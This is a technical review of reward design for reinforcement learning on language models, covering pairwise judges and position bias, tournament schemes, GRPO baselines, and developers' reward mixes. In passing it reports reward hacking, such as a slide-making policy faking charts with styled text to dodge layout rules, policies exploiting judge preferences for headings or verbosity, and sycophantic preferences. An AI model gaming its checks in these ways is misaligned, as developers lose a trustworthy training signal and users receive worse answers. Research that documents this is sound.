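A judge can tend to favour whichever output comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes second. The Bradley–Terry formula can account for this by adding a bonus to the score of the output in the favoured position. Suppose output Y scores 0.5 higher than X on quality, and coming first adds 1. The judge then picks X 62% of the time when X comes first, even though Y is better, and picks Y 82% of the time when Y comes first.

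The usual countermeasure is to ask twice, swapping the order. Averaged over both orders, Y wins 60% of the time, close to the 62% that an unbiased judge would give it. Another option is to count only the pairs in which both verdicts name the same winner. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds in favour of Y among those pairs are

e^(0.5 + 1) × e^(0.5 − 1) = e^1

The position bonus cancels exactly, and Y wins 73% of the pairs whose verdicts agree. But 58% of all pairs get contradictory verdicts and so produce no result.

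ArenaRL's judge scores both outputs in each order, and the program adds the scores from the two orders. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, drop pairs from the update when the two orders give contradictory verdicts. This would remove every pair if the judge chose purely by position, but only half if it chose at random, because two random verdicts agree half the time. Yang and colleagues ask the judge only once but shuffle the outputs first, so no output gains from position bias on average, although the bias is still present in each verdict.

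### Deciding which outputs meet

Swapping doubles the number of calls to the judge, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Eight outputs form 28 pairs, which require 56 calls for every prompt. The table compares this with schemes that need fewer calls. Its last column gives results from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a travel-planning model with five of the schemes and measured how often judges preferred its answers to those of a strong commercial model. Before this training, judges preferred its answers 16.4% of the time.

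| Scheme for 8 outputs | Comparisons | Calls in both orders | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disjoint pairs | 4 | 8 | – |
| Every output against one pivot | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Knockout with a random draw | 7 | 14 | – |
| Swiss system | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with a random draw | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Pivot, then a seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

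Comparing outputs in random disjoint pairs only divides the group into winners and losers. A good output can lose because it was paired with the best one, and a poor output can win because it was paired with the worst. Comparing every output with the same pivot is fairer, but win-or-loss verdicts alone don't separate two outputs that both beat the pivot. ArenaRL gets a finer ranking from the pivot because its judge also gives scores.

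A knockout finds the best output with few comparisons but can rank the others wrongly. Even if the judge never errs, the second-best of eight outputs has a 1/7 chance of being paired with the best in the first round, in which case it ties with the worst. It reaches the final only 4/7 of the time. The Swiss system, borrowed from chess, gives every output three rounds of comparison, each against an output with the same record so far. In double elimination, an output is eliminated only after its second loss.

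ArenaRL uses seeding to reduce the effect of random pairings in its tournament. The policy generates a pivot output by always choosing its most likely token. Scores against this pivot determine the seeding, and the highest seed then meets the lowest. An output's final rank depends mainly on how far it advances, and average scores break ties between outputs eliminated in the same round. Ranks from first to last become evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0.

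Tournament-GRPO runs a knockout tournament several times, with a new draw each time, and gives an output one point for each win. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the best of eight outputs earns 3 points every time, and the second-best averages 1.43. A single knockout would give the second-best 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on which round it met the best in.

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing all pairs and used half as many calls. The test had only 250 questions, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The results support the claim that a developer can skip many of the comparisons, but they don't establish the order of the schemes in the middle of the table.

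### Comparisons against scores

ArenaRL's main experiment compared the seeded knockout with GRPO trained on scores from the same judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The policies started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which the researchers first fine-tuned on examples of each task. The three tasks were travel planning with maps and timetables, writing research reports with a search engine, and ordinary writing. For travel and research, the win rates are again measured against a commercial model's answers.

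| Training | Travel, win rate | Research, share of answers completed | Research, win rate of completed answers | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 32% | 16.7% | 72.2 |
| Then GRPO on scores | 16.4% | 17% | 25.2% | 73.6 |
| Then ArenaRL | 41.8% | 99% | 64.3% | 80.3 |

These gains are large, but they can't all be attributed to pairwise comparison. When the judge compared two outputs, it read the model's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, whereas the scores for GRPO covered only the answer. The experiment therefore changed both what the judge saw and how it judged. On the research task, the GRPO policy completed answers to only 17 of the 100 test questions, so its win rate is based on a small sample. Much of ArenaRL's improvement on that task came from finishing its answers, since the other policies often reached the length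 limit before they gave one.

Qwen3-Max was also a judge in the travel and research tests, along with Claude Sonnet 4, and the reported win rates are averages over both. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. The results on the writing benchmarks, which score each text on its own, are somewhat reassuring in a different way. Bansal and colleagues had found that a reward model trained on comparisons lost its advantage when people tested it with ratings, but here the advantage of training on comparisons remained.

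ArenaRL's win rate on travel planning rose with group size, from 20.8% with 2 outputs per prompt to 32.5% with 8 and 41.8% with 16. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good plan, but 16 outputs require 60 judge calls per prompt even with the seeded knockout.

Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which every method used the same data, judge and number of training steps and differed only in how it turned judgements into rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and a rubric of five to seven items for each question. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after 600 and 1,100 steps. The model scored 32.1 before training. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that rescales each rubric item's scores separately before adding them up.

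| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Training time | Score at 600 steps | Score at 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | – | – | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, one score per rubric item | – | – | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, one score per rubric item | – | – | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 h | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 h | 51.0 | 53.0 |
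| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The policy trained on one overall score showed no net improvement, while all the policies trained on comparisons improved a lot. But GDPO used only separate scores and still matched the all-pairs method, so part of the problem with scores may be how GRPO adds them up. If all the outputs get similar scores on an item, that item has little influence on the total, even if its small differences are the informative ones. Umer and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their method also did worse when they rescaled its different aspects of quality together.

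The results don't show that knockouts train a better policy than comparing every pair. Three knockouts gave the best result at 600 steps and the worst of the four at 1,100, which looks like random variation between single training runs. Yang and colleagues also tried eight knockouts, and tournaments in which the judge picked two winners out of four. Their headline lead of 4.5 points over the all-pairs method compares the best of ten tournament settings with one all-pairs run. The ten settings averaged 51.8 at 1,100 steps, only 1.2 points above the all-pairs run.

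The better argument for knockouts is that running two of them took 29% less training time than comparing all pairs. Scoring outputs singly was much faster than either, at 11.5 hours on average. The judge has to read two long reports for each comparison, and later rounds of a knockout can't start until the earlier ones finish.

This test used the same judge as training. When Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, judge the policies from step 600, four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1, the all-pairs method 35.5, and the best score-based method 33.5. The methods differed little on a set of medical questions, where tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5, all pairs 51.7, and the best score-based method 50.6.

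Cao and colleagues used random disjoint pairs, the scheme that needs the fewest comparisons, to train small models to speak in character, for instance as the Tang poet Li Bai. The winner of a pair earns a positive reward and the loser a negative one. A winner's reward shrinks in proportion to how much longer it is than the shortest winner in the group. Each output can also earn a bonus for differing in meaning from the others. To evaluate the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers had a language model score its responses out of 5 for speaking style, and they counted how many clusters the responses formed when grouped by meaning.

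| Training | Speaking in character | Clusters of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.28 |
| GRPO on scores | 4.88 | 1.98 |
| Pairs, no bonus | 4.97 | 1.84 |
| Scores and bonus | 4.22 | 7.67 |
| Pairs and bonus | 4.99 | 2.27 |

GRPO on scores reached 4.88 without the bonus, so the drop to 4.22 shows that the bonus overwhelmed the scores when the two were combined. The paper instead concludes from the drop that comparisons are critical, but by themselves they added 0.09 to a mark that was already close to its maximum. A separate reward model built for role-play tests gave a similarly small gain over GRPO in longer conversations, 2.87 against 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, though the gains were larger for two smaller models.

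### Ranking scores instead of outputs

A developer can also keep an ordinary reward model and use only the order of its scores. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give the output with rank k in a group of G the advantage

2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1)

Four outputs, ranked from best to worst, get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, however far apart their scores are. This requires no extra judge calls, and the only comparisons are those the developer used beforehand to train the reward model. Choi and colleagues argue that such a model ranks outputs well but measures the gaps between them much less reliably, so GRPO is wrong to rely on the size of those gaps.

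The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same reward model for both methods. A language model judge rated GOPO's summaries of Reddit posts above GRPO's at every matched stage of training. By step 100, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO policy had reached GRPO's final reward, and its summaries beat those of the final GRPO policy 52% of the time.

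GOPO's speed may come partly from its larger advantages. With 8 outputs per prompt, they are about 31% larger than GRPO's in root-mean-square size, so the reward counts for more against the KL penalty. The paper links GOPO's larger gradients to a steeper rise in KL divergence. Comparing the two methods at equal KL, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, would separate this effect from other causes of the speed.

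GOPO also can't correct a reward model that gets the order wrong. If the reward model scores padded summaries higher, they rank first. When two outputs have almost equal scores, GOPO still ranks them a full step apart, even though the difference may be entirely error.

### When style breaks the tie

This weakness is more serious for judges that compare outputs directly. Two 2025 papers, *The Comparative Trap* and *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue that comparison can amplify a judge's superficial preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that a model could win comparisons by adding features the judge happened to favor, and that scores given to each output separately were harder to sway this way.

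Suppose four essays are equally good and differ only in how many headings they have, and the judge has a very slight bias toward headings. If it marks each essay out of ten, it gives all four an 8, because the bias is too small to change a rounded mark. If it compares them in pairs, the headings are the only difference between them, so the essay with the most headings wins all three of its comparisons. That essay gets an advantage of +0.50, as much as it would get for being far better than the others. Researchers proposed comparisons for outputs of nearly equal quality, but with such outputs a trivial bias can decide every comparison.

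Swapping the order of two essays doesn't stop a judge from choosing based on headings, because the headings move with the essay. The verdict is the same in both orders, so a rule that drops contradictory pairs will keep it. Allowing the judge to declare a tie might help, but Cao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both required their judges to name a winner. A rubric gives the judge better reasons to choose, at least where the outputs differ on the rubric's criteria.

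Sample outputs published by Cao and colleagues suggest what such a preference might look like. When the models were asked to answer as an emperor which behaviour counts as immoral, the policy trained with GRPO replied in a line or two. The policy trained on pairs gave long speeches, sometimes with stage directions, and one speech repeats a whole passage about envy word for word. The judge's instructions called for concise answers without redundancy, and the reward included a correction for length. A few samples don't prove that the judge favoured theatrical prose, but they are a reason to read the outputs as well as the scores.

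### What the baseline does when rewards depend on the group

When a model's outputs are ranked by their win rates against each other, each output affects its own baseline, so the usual proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged no longer applies.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens then. Take a group of K outputs, drawn independently from the policy. Let own(y) be the reward that output y can expect, and ext(y) the total reward that the other K − 1 outputs can expect when y is among them. If the baseline is the mean reward of the others, then on average the policy learns as if the reward for y were

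own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)

For an ordinary reward, y does not affect the rewards of the other outputs, so ext(y) is a constant and does not affect the update. For a reward that depends on the group, the second term penalises an output for raising the rewards of the others. Each output's reward is in effect the amount by which it beats the rest. These amounts sum to zero, which is why Gao and colleagues call the result a zero-sum tournament. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, as GRPO does, only changes the size of the step.

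This substantially weakens bonuses for variety. Suppose a group has two outputs, and each earns a bonus equal to its distance from the other. The two bonuses are equal, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the policy gets no reward for variety. With K outputs, a symmetric bonus of this kind keeps a fraction (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight, which is one third for 4 outputs, three sevenths for 8, and always less than half. Cao and colleagues' bonus also depends on the rest of the group, but its formula differs enough that these fractions don't apply exactly.

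Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions with the same spread of opinions as the people of a given country. Training with GRPO on two samples per question made the model settle on the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each output with its effect on the whole group's reward. It lowered the error to 0.08.

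In another experiment, the reward was quality multiplied by a bonus for differing from the other output. Before training, ten answers to the same prompt included 4.3 distinct answers on average. That average fell to 2.7 with GRPO and rose to 4.6 with Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO gave 23 seven times out of ten.

These experiments concern diversity bonuses and rewards for matching a distribution. None of them used win rates, so they are not evidence that ranking outputs makes a policy collapse.

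For win rates, the same theorem is reassuring. The win rates in a group always add up to K/2, so whatever y gains the others lose, and ext(y) equals K/2 − own(y). The expression above then becomes

own(y) × K/(K − 1) − a constant

and the update points in the same direction as it would without a baseline. There is also a shorter way to see this. The group's mean win rate is one half whichever outputs the policy draws, so subtracting it really is subtracting a constant. Gao and colleagues accordingly describe win rates as "harmless alone". If the developer adds another reward that doesn't depend on the group, such as one for correct formatting, the win rate counts for K/(K − 1) times its nominal weight against it. With 8 outputs, that is an excess of 14%.

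Team-GRPO would be the wrong correction here. It follows the gradient of the group's total reward, and win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so the average update would be zero. With win rates, GRPO in effect performs the self-play of Nash learning, so the policy can keep circling if the judge's preferences form a cycle. Gao and colleagues prove that an update of this kind is not the gradient of any function of the policy's probabilities, so there is no hidden objective that it steadily increases.

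## Late 2026: Choosing between an answer key, a score and a comparison

Developers of large models seldom rely on one kind of reward. Most of their recent technical reports describe using programs to check whatever can be checked automatically and language models to judge the rest. Developers still use human judgements, but often as data for training the models that judge.

### Rewards in recent technical reports

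*GLM-5* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of training, describing a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhipu ran reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on long tasks that require tools, and finally on general conversation. The reasoning stage covered mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, with an all-or-nothing reward for each output. For mathematics and science, Zhipu kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. The next stage added more than 10,000 software tasks whose results a program can verify.

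Zhipu mixed three signals for general conversation. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned reward models are efficient and give steady scores, but policies exploit them more easily. Judges that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their verdicts vary more. Zhipu gives these as its reasons for the mixture, not as measured results.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement. Rules and test cases supply the reward where results are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge, guided by rubrics, instead of the reward model it previously trained to return only a score. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says this takes only a small set of human annotations. A policy that judges its own work may overlook its own errors. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training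 a small model to judge its own solutions barely improved its judgement, though DeepSeek's model is far larger.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses comparisons more directly. For open-ended requests, a judge compares each output with a fixed reference answer and estimates the chance that the output is better. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot, had already combined verifiable rewards with a rubric that the model applied to its own outputs.

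| Model | Where results can be verified | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Verifiable rewards | The model's own criticism, using a rubric |
| GLM-5 | All-or-nothing rewards from judges or test systems | Rules, learned reward models and written evaluations |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules for logic, code and instructions; a model checker for science and mathematics | Comparison with a fixed reference; a rubric for research reports |
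| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | The policy as judge, using rubrics |

StepFun published two tests of its choices, both on an internal model. Over 450 training steps, a model-based checker for science and mathematics beat the rule-based math-verify by 2.0% on average. Over 200 steps, adding a component called MetaRM to the judge that makes comparisons raised scores on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%. These results help a developer refine a reward signal, but neither test measured whether comparisons work better than a rubric or an answer key.

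*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but warns that developers often document these practices only partly. The criteria are also not always used as rewards. Zhipu used the GLM-5 criteria that the survey cites, such as creativity and consistency in role-play, to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning.

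Developers who train with different rewards for different tasks still have to combine the results in one model. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain with GRPO, then merged more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. The final policy π writes its own outputs, and training lowers

Σ w_i KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π_i is a specialist and w_i its weight. Nobody has to decide how many points of essay quality are worth one solved equation, because each reward shaped only its own specialist, although someone still has to set the weights.

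GLM-5's last training stage also used distillation, to recover skills from earlier stages that had faded. The teachers were models saved at the end of those stages, and each token's advantage was log(π_teacher/π). If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. Since every token gets its own advantage, this stage needed only one output per prompt, whereas the reasoning stage used groups of 32 outputs.

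*K2-Horizon* (2026) instead merged the specialists for its largest model by combining their weights directly, then applied some supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek claims that distillation avoids the performance loss that often follows such merging.

### OpenAI's service and its closure

OpenAI previewed its reinforcement fine-tuning service in December 2024 and recommended it for tasks that are easy to grade against a correct answer. Customers had to supply training data, validation data and a grader, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*. The service launched generally in May 2025 for the reasoning model o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Dev Digest*. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* reports a 40% improvement for Accordance, a customer working on tax and accounting, but does not describe the test.

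According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a grader could match text exactly, measure its similarity to a reference, run the customer's Python code, or have another model score the output. Customers could also combine several graders with a formula. Every option scored one output at a time, so the service had no reward that ranked a policy's outputs against each other.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* sets out conditions for success. Experts working independently should reach the same answer. The model must already succeed sometimes, and its scores must not all be at the minimum or maximum, because the policy learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. The correct answer should also be hard to guess. Suppose a model can work out 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It earns the reward on 40% of the questions, and half of those rewards come from guesses. With ten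 options, the share from guesses falls to 29%.

The condition about initial success need not hold for every prompt. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to decide when to switch from a default tool to a hammer under nine different rules. When training succeeded, the policy learned to try the other tool after any failure under all nine rules. In one run, the policy never tried the hammer under one of the rules during training, but success on related tasks still raised its probability of switching there by 93 percentage points.

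According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped new training for those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027, but o4-mini, the only model available for reinforcement, is due to shut down on 23 October 2026 along with its fine-tuned versions. The evaluation platform that used the same graders closes on 30 November. The closure ends a self-service product and is not evidence against the method, which developers still use on their own models.

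### What should decide the choice

An answer key works best if one correct answer exists and a checker can recognise it however the policy writes it. Experts also need to agree on the key, because otherwise the reward depends on whose key the developer uses.

Reinforcement learning in general does not require experts to agree, though. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed, and training on their choices still produced a model that people clearly preferred. The reason for the disagreement matters more. Disagreements caused by slips or close calls average out over many judgements. If the experts hold different standards, pooling their judgements can hide what a minority needs, and the developer should state the intended standard in the prompt or a rubric.

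A check must also be hard to fool, and even objective rules can be fooled. *CogEvol* (2026) trained a policy to make presentation slides. Rules about layout, such as whether elements collide or tables overflow, supplied 40% of the reward, and a model that looked at the slide supplied the rest. The developers went through five versions of the rules as the policy found ways around them. At one point it avoided the rules for charts by making fake charts out of styled text, so the developers added a penalty for those. Whenever they changed the reward, they re-scored every baseline, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

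OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, whereas Zhipu used all-or-nothing rewards for reasoning. Partial credit helps when complete successes are rare, because the policy can still learn from differences within a group of failures. But the policy may also learn to earn partial credit without ever solving the problem. An all-or-nothing reward is therefore safer once the policy succeeds reasonably often.

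A reference answer becomes less useful when good outputs differ in kind. Correct solutions to an equation end in the same number, but two good stories may not share a sentence. A rubric can allow for more variety if someone can list what the good outputs have in common, while comparing two outputs doesn't require such a list.

It does need a judge who can see the difference that matters, and this is the main argument against comparisons for factual work. Suppose one answer is correct but plain, and another is wrong but convincing. A rater spots the error with probability d, and otherwise chooses the convincing answer with probability q. The correct answer wins with probability

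d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

If the rater spots the error 30% of the time (d = 0.3) and prefers the wrong answer 80% of the time when they miss it (q = 0.8), the correct answer wins only 44% of comparisons, and optimisation magnifies the slight preference for the wrong answer. With the same q, the rater must spot the error at least 37.5% of the time for the correct answer to win half.

Sharma and colleagues found that both crowdworkers and Claude 2's reward model sometimes preferred a response that agreed with a mistaken user to one that corrected the mistake and explained why. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training a small policy with the Athene reward model made it worse at mathematics but better at creative writing.

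Separate ratings have the same weakness. Seeing two answers together may even help, because the rater can see where they contradict each other and check that point. But the rater then needs a source, a calculator or an answer key to find out which answer is right.

The length of the training run also matters, because a longer run gives the policy more time to find errors in the signal. DeepSeek kept R1's training on learned preference rewards short for this reason, but a developer can also revise the signal during training. In *MetaRubric* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with a changing rubric scored 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.83 for the baseline. Retraining with the final rubric from the start scored 9.04, which recovered about 5% of the gain. On a second benchmark, it recovered 21%. The paper suggests that the revisions had matched the policy's changing errors,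 so requirements that helped late in training were less useful early on, though these results come from individual runs.

### What each judgement costs

Rule checks are the cheapest way to grade answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes them as having zero latency and no learned parameters, which is nearly true when the check only matches two numbers. Running code takes longer, and OpenAI allowed its customers' Python graders up to two minutes each. OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost $100 per hour of training, as VentureBeat reported, and the billed time included grading as well as sampling and updates.

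Comparing outputs takes longer than scoring them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with research reports, training took nearly eight times as long when the judge compared every pair of outputs as when it scored each one separately.

Human comparisons are too slow to supply the rewards directly in a long training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million outputs during training. People judging them in pairs, using each output once, would have made about 2.7 million comparisons. At the five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took over a short video clip, that is 3,700 hours of work. At five minutes for a pair of long texts, it is about 222,000 hours.

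Expert comparisons cost less when they are used to test the judge. OpenAI advised customers to check that the judge's scores rank answers in the same order as experts did. A few hundred expert comparisons can expose a bad judge before it scores millions of outputs.

### A mathematics problem

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, which is 2,500. An answer key rewards any output that ends in 2,500. One output might contain a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Another might contain only a guess, based on the first few sums (1, 4 and 9), that the total is 50², or 2,500. Both would earn the full reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) says that such rewards lead to optimising for correct answers "regardless of reasoning path".

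A rubric could include a mark for justifying the formula, though its judge might accept a bad proof. The same paper describes a mixture of the two signals,

R = λ R_process + (1 − λ) R_outcome

where the process reward is for the steps and the outcome reward is for the final number. If both run from 0 to 1, then at λ = 0.9 a solution with perfect marks for its steps and a wrong total earns 0.9, while a bare 2,500 earns 0.1. At λ = 0.1 the order is reversed. The smaller λ is safer where the answer key is more reliable than the judge of the steps.

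A comparison could reward the clearer of two correct solutions, but it also produces a winner when both are wrong. Giving the comparison a small weight doesn't solve this under GRPO. If all four outputs fail, the answer key gives them equal rewards, so all the variation comes from the comparison. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which restores the advantages to full size however small the weight was, and the policy learns to write wrong solutions that the comparison favors.

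It is better to let the comparison count only for correct outputs. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward could be

c × (1 + w × win rate)

with w a small weight. A group of failures then teaches nothing, as it should, while a group of correct solutions can still teach the policy to explain itself clearly.

### A summary of a patient's record

A hospital record might contain a penicillin allergy, a dose of a blood thinner and a pending test result. An answer key can check these facts one at a time, especially if the policy has to list them in fixed fields. It works badly for checking a whole summary. "Penicillin allergy" and "no penicillin allergy" share most of their words, so a measure of word overlap would barely distinguish them.

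A rubric for grading summaries of patient records can require the allergy, the correct dose and the pending test. A summary may still score well if it invents a diagnosis that no criterion forbids, or if it puts the urgent point last. A doctor comparing two summaries could see that one is better organised and more useful. But a doctor without time to read the record can't know what either summary left out, and may choose a fluent one that omits the allergy.

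The reward depends on how the developer combines the marks. If the score is the plain average of five facts, a summary that omits only the allergy still scores 0.8. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a weighted sum for research reports, with 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 each for format and citations, and 0.1 for searching. A report that failed every rubric criterion could still get half the total. For the patient's summary, the developer could multiply by the marks for essential facts, so that one dangerous omission brings the reward to zero. OpenAI's combined graders allowed this kind of formula.

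Doctors could then compare only the summaries that pass, with the record open beside them. Their choices would decide order, emphasis and length, which they can judge well, and the checks would cover the facts that a busy reader is likely to miss.

### A short story

A short story has no answer key beyond the requirements in the prompt. A program can check the word limit, and a judge can check that the story contains a lighthouse keeper if the user asked for one. A rubric can add criteria for plot, dialogue and a consistent point of view, but a story could meet them all and still be dull.

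Models can write usable rubrics for such tasks. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from 19,000 rubrics produced by a larger model. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its writing using the small model's criteria, it scored 0.803, the same as with human-curated rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.864 with the small model's criteria and 0.838 with the human-curated ones. This test used the rubrics only to guide revisions, so it doesn't show how well they would work as a reward over thousands of training steps.

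A judge comparing two stories can weigh voice, surprise and ending together, without marking each one. But the evidence that comparisons work better for stories is weaker than this suggests. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, comparisons came last in creative writing, though the judge gave only a win or a loss against one fixed reference answer. StepFun's judge returns a probability of winning, which can distinguish between two stories that both lose. A fixed reference lets the developer see whether the policy is improving, but the developer has to replace it once nearly every output beats it.

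Comparisons can also help train a model to write rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a rubric writer on human preferences. Policies trained with its rubrics did better than those trained with general rubrics written by people or query-specific ones written by GPT-5. The experiments covered research reports, whose merits are easier to list than those of a story.

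For stories, the judge's taste may be a bigger problem than its accuracy. Zhipu observed that optimising on only model-generated text tends to produce verbose, formulaic writing, and it added responses by skilled human writers as style examples. A developer training a model to write stories could do the same, and could ask several readers with different tastes to compare the results. If the readers disagree, a single average score would favour one style, but naming the intended audience in the prompt would let the policy learn more than one.
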